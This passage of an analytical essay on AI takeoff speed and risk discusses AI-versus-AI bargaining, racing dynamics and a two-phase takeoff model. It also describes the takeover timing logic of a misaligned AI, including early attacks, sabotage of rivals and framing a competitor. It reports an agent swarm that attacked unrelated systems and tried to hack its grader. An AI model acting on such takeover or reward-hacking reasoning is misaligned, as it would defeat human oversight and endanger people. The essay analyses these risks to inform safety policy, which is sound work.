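In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that twenty superintelligences with different goals would naturally cooperate with each other and leave humanity out, because they could reason reliably about one another's code and people couldn't. In his example, one AI, whose goal is to make staples, designs tiny machines, and another, whose goal is to make paperclips, checks the designs for safety. The staple AI could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that let a dangerous design through. If the paperclip AI could verify that commitment,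 it would have a reason to approve the design. A safety plan that relied on the two AIs distrusting each other would then fail.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume, by contrast, that AIs will fight instead of bargaining. Their reasons come from James Fearon's work on why states go to war. Each side has secrets and a reason to bluff, and neither can trust the other to keep a deal. A weaker AI that gave up resources in exchange for peace would make the stronger one better able to attack it later. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say humans could then become a "civilian casualty" of a conflict that had nothing to do with them.

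Which of these is more likely depends on whether AIs can verify each other's promises. Today's developers can't read a model's intentions from its parameters, and a rival AI might not have access to those parameters. Early superintelligences may therefore be poor at making the deals Yudkowsky describes and more likely to fight, while later ones might be better at making them. Progress in verification would reduce the risk of war among AIs but make it easier for misaligned ones to join forces against people. Aligned AIs could also use the same methods to make agreements on our behalf. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay in favour of spreading AI among many actors, expresses hope for such agreements.

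Critch's "flash economy" story describes a catastrophe that requires no plot against people. Automated organisations trade with human companies and make almost everyone richer, so governments are slow to object. Early in the second year, three of these organisations begin covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. They divide the planet into three sectors to avoid a war, and eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need. Aligning or shutting down one of the three wouldn't help much, because competition would favour whichever organisations still expanded fastest.

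This is partly a story about misalignment, because the organisations' goals are wrong, but the main causes are competition and dependence, as in gradual erosion. It therefore weakens the claim that erosion always needs many years. How much it weakens that claim depends on details nobody can support yet, such as a factory that takes about six hours to assemble. Critch takes no position on exactly how fast such a story could happen.

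### Rival owners with obedient AIs

Even if every AI did what its owners wanted, some of those owners could be hostile states. Critch's "flash war" begins with two countries that use AI to watch each other's weapons and threaten total retaliation against any attack. One system malfunctions and reports an attack that isn't happening. The resulting war kills everyone, both in the version where the system retaliates automatically and in the version where it misinforms the officials who make the decision.

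Time for human judgement is an important protection here. If each country's system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm on any day, there is about a 30% chance of at least one during a six-month takeoff. If officials have time to recognise 19 out of 20 false alarms, the chance that one leads to war falls to about 2%. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was false. A government that thought an AI could disarm it within an hour might not leave that decision to an officer.

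The takeoff also gives governments a reason to start a war deliberately. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects armed forces without superintelligence to be hopelessly outclassed within years, which would give a state that is falling behind a reason to strike first. If several projects are close together, the leading state may be afraid too, since it could lose its lead within weeks. Leaders might then have only days to decide whether to go to war, relying on advice from AIs they had hardly tested.

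Close competition also discourages testing. Imagine two projects, either of which could win. A week of tests would cut the risk that a project's AI causes a catastrophe from 20% to 10%, but a project that tests while its rival doesn't will lose the race. Each project values its own safe victory at 1, its rival's safe victory at 0.3 and a catastrophe at 0. The table shows the first project's expected value.

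| | Rival tests | Rival skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| First project tests | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| First project skips the tests | 0.80 | 0.52 |

Each project does better by skipping safety tests, whatever its rival does. So both skip them, although they would be better off if they both ran them. If only one project tests, the world is no safer, because its rival's untested AI wins.

A greater danger would make cooperation easier. If an untested AI had a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe, skipping the tests would be worth only 0.40 against a rival that tested. Each project would then prefer to test as long as it was sure the other would too. Inspection might be enough to maintain an agreement to test, whereas with a 20% chance of catastrophe the agreement would also need penalties. But companies disagree about which of these numbers is closer to the truth.

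A project with a long lead could run the week of tests without any agreement. This is an advantage of a concentrated takeoff, and it means having several projects can increase the risk of misalignment as well as the risk of war. The alternative is for all the projects to slow down together. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal of this kind from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group that wants to delay superintelligence until 2040.

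### Attacking too early

Competition might also make misaligned AIs easier to catch. An AI trying to fill the universe with paperclips conflicts with one trying to fill it with pencils, so each new AI with different goals threatens those that already exist. Waiting makes an AI stronger, but it also gives rivals time to appear. If *P* is its chance of overpowering humanity and *N* is the number of equally strong AIs that would then fight for control, its chance of fully achieving its goal is about *P*/*N*.

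In the following example, *P* starts at 1% and doubles every month, and *N* starts at 1.

| Month | *P* | *P*/*N* if rivals grow by half each month | *P*/*N* if rivals triple each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 4% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 16% | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 64% | 5.6% | 0.09% |

The AI should wait if rivals multiply slowly, but if they multiply quickly, its best chance is to attack immediately, even though it will almost certainly fail. The weakest AIs have the most reason to hurry, as does a model that expects its developers to replace it with a version that has different goals.

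Rivals change the treacherous turn, because an AI with less to gain from waiting will attack at worse odds. If rivals mean it can expect to get only 5% of what it wants by waiting, it will attack once its chance of success passes 5%. People would then see failed takeovers, sabotage of other developers, and AIs reporting on one another to win human trust. It would be much less likely that many misaligned AIs were waiting to attack while the world looked normal.

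These warnings could be dangerous. If ten AIs each attack with an independent 5% chance of success, there is about a 40% chance that at least one succeeds. An AI might also stage a smaller attack and let a competitor take the blame, so that frightened governments would stop anyone from building new rivals.

The reasoning depends on the AIs having unlimited, incompatible goals and being unable to make deals. If one AI wanted red paperclips and another wanted blue, they could agree to make some of each, and then wait together. The reasoning also works better in a takeoff that lasts years. If the first dangerous AI becomes overwhelmingly strong within weeks, it has little to fear from rivals that don't exist yet. In a fast takeoff with several close competitors, the AIs would have a strong reason to attack early, but people might have only days to learn from the first failed attack before a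 stronger AI tried.

### What this does to the argument

A fast takeoff with several winners satisfies Speed but not Concentration. Misalignment could still be the main danger, because misaligned AIs that worked together could take the place of the single winner. How likely that is depends on whether the projects share faults and on how many AIs have to fail before people lose control.

Take four projects, each with a 20% chance of producing a misaligned AI, and let war and misuse add a 15% risk of a comparable catastrophe. (Each catastrophe again has exactly one cause.)

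| What a catastrophe from misalignment requires | Risk from misalignment | Share of the total risk |
|---|---|---|
| One misaligned AI, with independent faults | 59% | 80% |
| A fault that all four share | 20% | 57% |
| Four misaligned AIs, with independent faults | 0.16% | 1% |

In the first case, good AIs can't stop a bad one, and Yudkowsky thought such a world was doomed. In the last case, a single aligned AI is enough to protect everyone, and nearly all the remaining danger comes from the people who own the AIs. The takeoff could last six months in all of these cases, so its speed can't determine which risk is largest.

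## When slow progress comes first and fast progress later

A takeoff can change speed. AI could improve at a manageable pace for years while companies, governments and criminals put it to use, and then go far beyond human ability within months. People would face the risks of a slow transition first and those of a fast one afterwards, and the fast phase couldn't undo a catastrophe from the slow one. Bostrom's measure of takeoff, which starts at human-level AI, would leave out much of the slow phase.

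### Why progress might start slowly

Suppose, as before, that AI does its share of AI research instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace. In the table, AI's share grows steadily for four years and then a little more slowly.

| Year | Share of research done by AI | Years of ordinary progress made | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 40% | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.5 | 5.4 |
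| 4 | 80% | 5 | 10.4 |
| 5 | 95% | 20 | 30.4 |

About two-thirds of the progress comes in the fifth and final year, even though AI's share rises by less that year than in any earlier one. The example ignores the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which would make the final speedup smaller.

Tom Davidson reached a similar conclusion in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, which estimates the time from AI that could do 20% of tasks to AI that could do all of them. Assuming no sudden jumps, he gave about a 15% chance that this would take less than a year and a 60% chance of less than five. One of his reasons is that the gap between the two kinds of AI may be small. Human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and by his estimate a model three times as large would need about ten times as much computation to train. The comparison with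 chimpanzees is loose, but his forecast also rests on his expectation that AI will be improving very quickly by the time it can do 20% of tasks.

The length of the slow phase depends heavily on how much partial automation speeds up research. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than its predecessor had, in significant part because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before then. A smaller early speedup gives people more years with capable AI, but doesn't necessarily make the final phase slower.

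### When the fast phase stalls

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's 2025 paper for Forethought describes a contrasting "bumpy" scenario. AI takes over software research and progress is rapid, but it slows after about three orders of magnitude. Further gains depend on better chips and perhaps new factories, so the next explosion starts rather slowly and becomes extremely fast only later. People might spend years with AI somewhat better than the best human researchers, and could easily mistake the slowdown for the end of the takeoff.

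In Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's "gradual" scenario, progress starts at about its 2020–2024 pace and accelerates as AI and robots take over the whole chain of chip production, until effective computing power doubles within months or less. Progress is also slow first and fast later here, but this scenario supports the argument about misalignment less well than a late software explosion would, because factories are hard to hide and have many owners. They point out that people have done relatively little strategic thinking about either scenario.

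### Adding up the risks

Suppose the slow phase lasts five years, with a 2% yearly hazard of a catastrophe from misuse or conflict. The exposure formula gives a 9.5% risk over those five years. A fast phase follows, with a 15% step risk from misalignment. People face that risk only if they survive the slow phase, and they have a 90.5% chance of doing so, so it adds 13.6 percentage points. The total risk is 23.1%, and misalignment makes up about 59% of it.

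Misalignment is still the largest risk in this example, but it is far from being nearly all of the danger. Changing only the length of the slow phase gives these results:

| Length of slow phase | Misuse and conflict | Misalignment | Misalignment's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 1.7% | 14.8% | 90% |
| 2 years | 3.9% | 14.4% | 79% |
| 5 years | 9.5% | 13.6% | 59% |
| 7 years | 13.1% | 13.0% | 50% |
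| 10 years | 18.1% | 12.3% | 40% |

The fast phase could last five weeks in every row. The comparison depends on how long people live with dangerous AI before it starts, and forecasts of the fast phase are little help in estimating that.

Which risk is the main one also depends on when somebody asks. After four years without a catastrophe, only one year of the slow phase remains, and it carries a 2% risk. Misalignment then makes up 88% of the remaining danger. Two people could accept every number in the example and still disagree about the main risk because one is looking ahead from the first year and the other from the fifth.

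A hazard of 2% a year is high for catastrophes as permanent as an AI takeover. Most wars and terrorist attacks leave survivors who can rebuild. If only a tenth of the hazard came from events nobody could recover from, misalignment's share would rise to 94%. Much of the disagreement about the slow phase is therefore about whether its disasters would be permanent, rather than how many there would be.

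Reversing the order has a modest effect by itself. If the 15% step risk comes first and the five years of exposure follow, as could happen in the bumpy scenario, the total is still 23.1% and misalignment's share is 65%. But AI would be more capable during those five years than in the original example, so misuse might be more dangerous. If that raised the hazard to 5% a year, misalignment's share would fall to 44%. The first burst might also stop before any AI could take over, and then part of the step risk would come later.

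The calculation leaves out harm from misaligned AI during the slow phase. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, without being asked to, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could hijack computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

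If a quarter of the slow-phase hazard came from misaligned AI, misalignment's share of the total would rise from 59% to 69%. That would be a reason to worry more about misalignment, but it would be unrelated to the speed of progress. People can also learn from an accident with a weaker AI, as long as they survive it.

### How the slow phase changes the fast one

The other, more serious simplification is that the example fixes the step risk at 15% regardless of what happens in the preceding five years, even though those years would largely determine how prepared people were.

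*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* presents the hopeful case. It was written by two people trying to state the reasoning behind OpenAI's strategy, which they don't fully accept. They argue that a year during takeoff is worth more than a year before it. During takeoff, researchers can experiment on very powerful systems and use each generation of AI to help align the next. Governments tend to regulate what they can already see, and ordinary people learn to live with AI by using it. Amodei makes a similar point about the 2023 calls for a pause. He thinks studying alignment on the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, whereas researchers can learn a great deal from current models.

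More time doesn't guarantee a better response, though. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak contrasts the quick reaction to Covid-19 with the slow reaction to climate change. He fears AI risk may look to governments more like climate change, because it is diffuse and politically contested until it suddenly becomes acute.

Barak also describes how a slow phase could make the fast one worse. In his scenario, people blame AI for widespread job losses, and opposition slows data centre construction. Companies reserve their scarce computing power for their most profitable customers. Then terrorists use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic, and the US government panics and restricts all new models. The best systems now run only inside AI companies and national security agencies. China stops releasing open models and starts its own secret programme. Eventually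 one side believes it has a large but temporary advantage and strikes first.

No single event in this story would count as an existential catastrophe until the end. Barak guesses that if the transition goes badly, it will be through a combination of causes like this one. The restrictions are a response to misuse, but they hide AI from outside researchers, which makes both misalignment and abuse by the owners harder to catch. Owners who had grown rich and influential during the slow phase would also be better able to resist inspection.

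These indirect effects could easily outweigh the direct ones. If people use the five years well and halve the step risk to 7.5%, the total risk falls from 23.1% to 16.3%. If secrecy and racing double the step risk to 30%, the total rises to 36.7%. These totals differ by about 20 percentage points, twice what misuse and conflict contribute directly. In the worse case, misalignment makes up 74% of the risk, although a terrorist attack and the reaction to it would have caused much of the increase. The causes are therefore less separate than they appear in the table, and preventing misuse early may be one of the better ways to reduce the risk of misalignment later.

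### Where December 2026 fits

By late 2026, criminals also had AI agents. On 3 November, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. AI was finding software flaws at a rapidly increasing rate, but experts had not yet seen a matching increase in attackers exploiting them (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were running automated hacking tools, originally meant for testing defences, on cheap open models or on other models through illicitly resold access (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). On 5 December, according to Newsweek, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure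 around the world since at least October.

This misuse came before any takeoff, and it shows that people will do harm with AI without waiting for superintelligence. It is much weaker evidence for a yearly hazard of 2%. The NCSC said attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools that gave them no new capability. Its 2026 report, *The impact of AI on cyber threat*, likewise predicts that AI will make hostile actors faster and more efficient without changing their goals much. Barak thinks AI will eventually help defenders more than attackers because it makes fixing software cheap, though attackers may adopt it sooner. He is less sure about biological weapons, where a single success could do far more damage.

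AI had also begun to speed up its own development. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). In the simple example above, research goes twice as fast when AI does half of it. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments reconsider any plan that assumes a long wait for human-level AI if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. But Amodei said at the end of November that AI could not yet build its successors without human help.

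A doubling is consistent with both the start of a fast phase and the temporary speed-up that Forethought expects if the feedback is too weak to sustain acceleration. Forecasters who accept the same recent evidence differ by years. In *AI Takeoff*, the LessWrong user ronbodkin (2026) adapted a model from the AI Futures Project. The project's median date for an AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all white-collar work was July 2027. He assumed that AI would be slow to learn which measured improvements have real value, because that is hard to check, and his model reached the same milestone in February 2029. When he changed only this assumption, letting the skill improve as quickly as the project assumes, the date moved 20 months earlier, to June 2027.

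In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, long the best-known defender of slow takeoff, predicted very rapid progress soon, with a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months, and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Mowshowitz also reports that many people are sceptical. Christiano's change of mind deserves some weight because he had argued for the opposite view for years, but his new view is still a forecast. In December 2026, capable AI was already widely used, but people couldn't yet know whether or when a fast phase would follow.

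### Attempts to slow the fast phase

If a fast phase is coming, people could try to make it last longer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlines US legislation that includes outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies, and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build later ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day wait.

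The wait targets the feedback loop behind a software explosion. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests how a law could enforce a similar wait. A company would send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of each new version of a model, and could use that version only for safety testing until the waiting period ended. Training could continue in the meantime, because blocking it would encourage companies to submit fewer versions for testing and would let unused improvements pile up and arrive all at once.

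A waiting period would delay AI progress less than one might expect, because companies would carry on with their previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

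Amodei hoped that pacing might provide an extra year or two, but Gould and Bostock point out that this rule would not provide that much. Häggström (2026) is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, comparing AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h and Anthropic's 14 days to slowing to 85 km/h. Lifland welcomes the wait but thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years. He wants an immediate pause in AI research and then an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

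Even a four-month delay could be worthwhile. At a hazard of 2% a year, another 126 days of exposure adds about 0.7 percentage points of risk. In the two-phase example, the delay would reduce the total risk if it cut the step risk from 15% to below 14.4%. At a hazard of 10% a year, the step risk would have to fall below 12%. Whether researchers could achieve that in four months depends largely on how many faults already show in weaker models.

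David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in December. He argues that an established company is asking for rules that would protect it from competition. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the plan's reception outside Anthropic as chilly. Sacks has a point about mandatory audits and resident evaluators, which a rich company can afford more easily than a newcomer. His objection is less persuasive against the waiting period, because that rule most burdens whichever company has just built the strongest model. A rule could also slow the loop even if the company proposing it is acting out of self-interest.

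A US law wouldn't bind Chinese developers, however. If China were nine months behind, a 126-day delay would use up nearly half of the American lead unless China slowed down too. That could make the takeoff less concentrated, but American companies that saw the gap closing might spend less of the extra time on safety.
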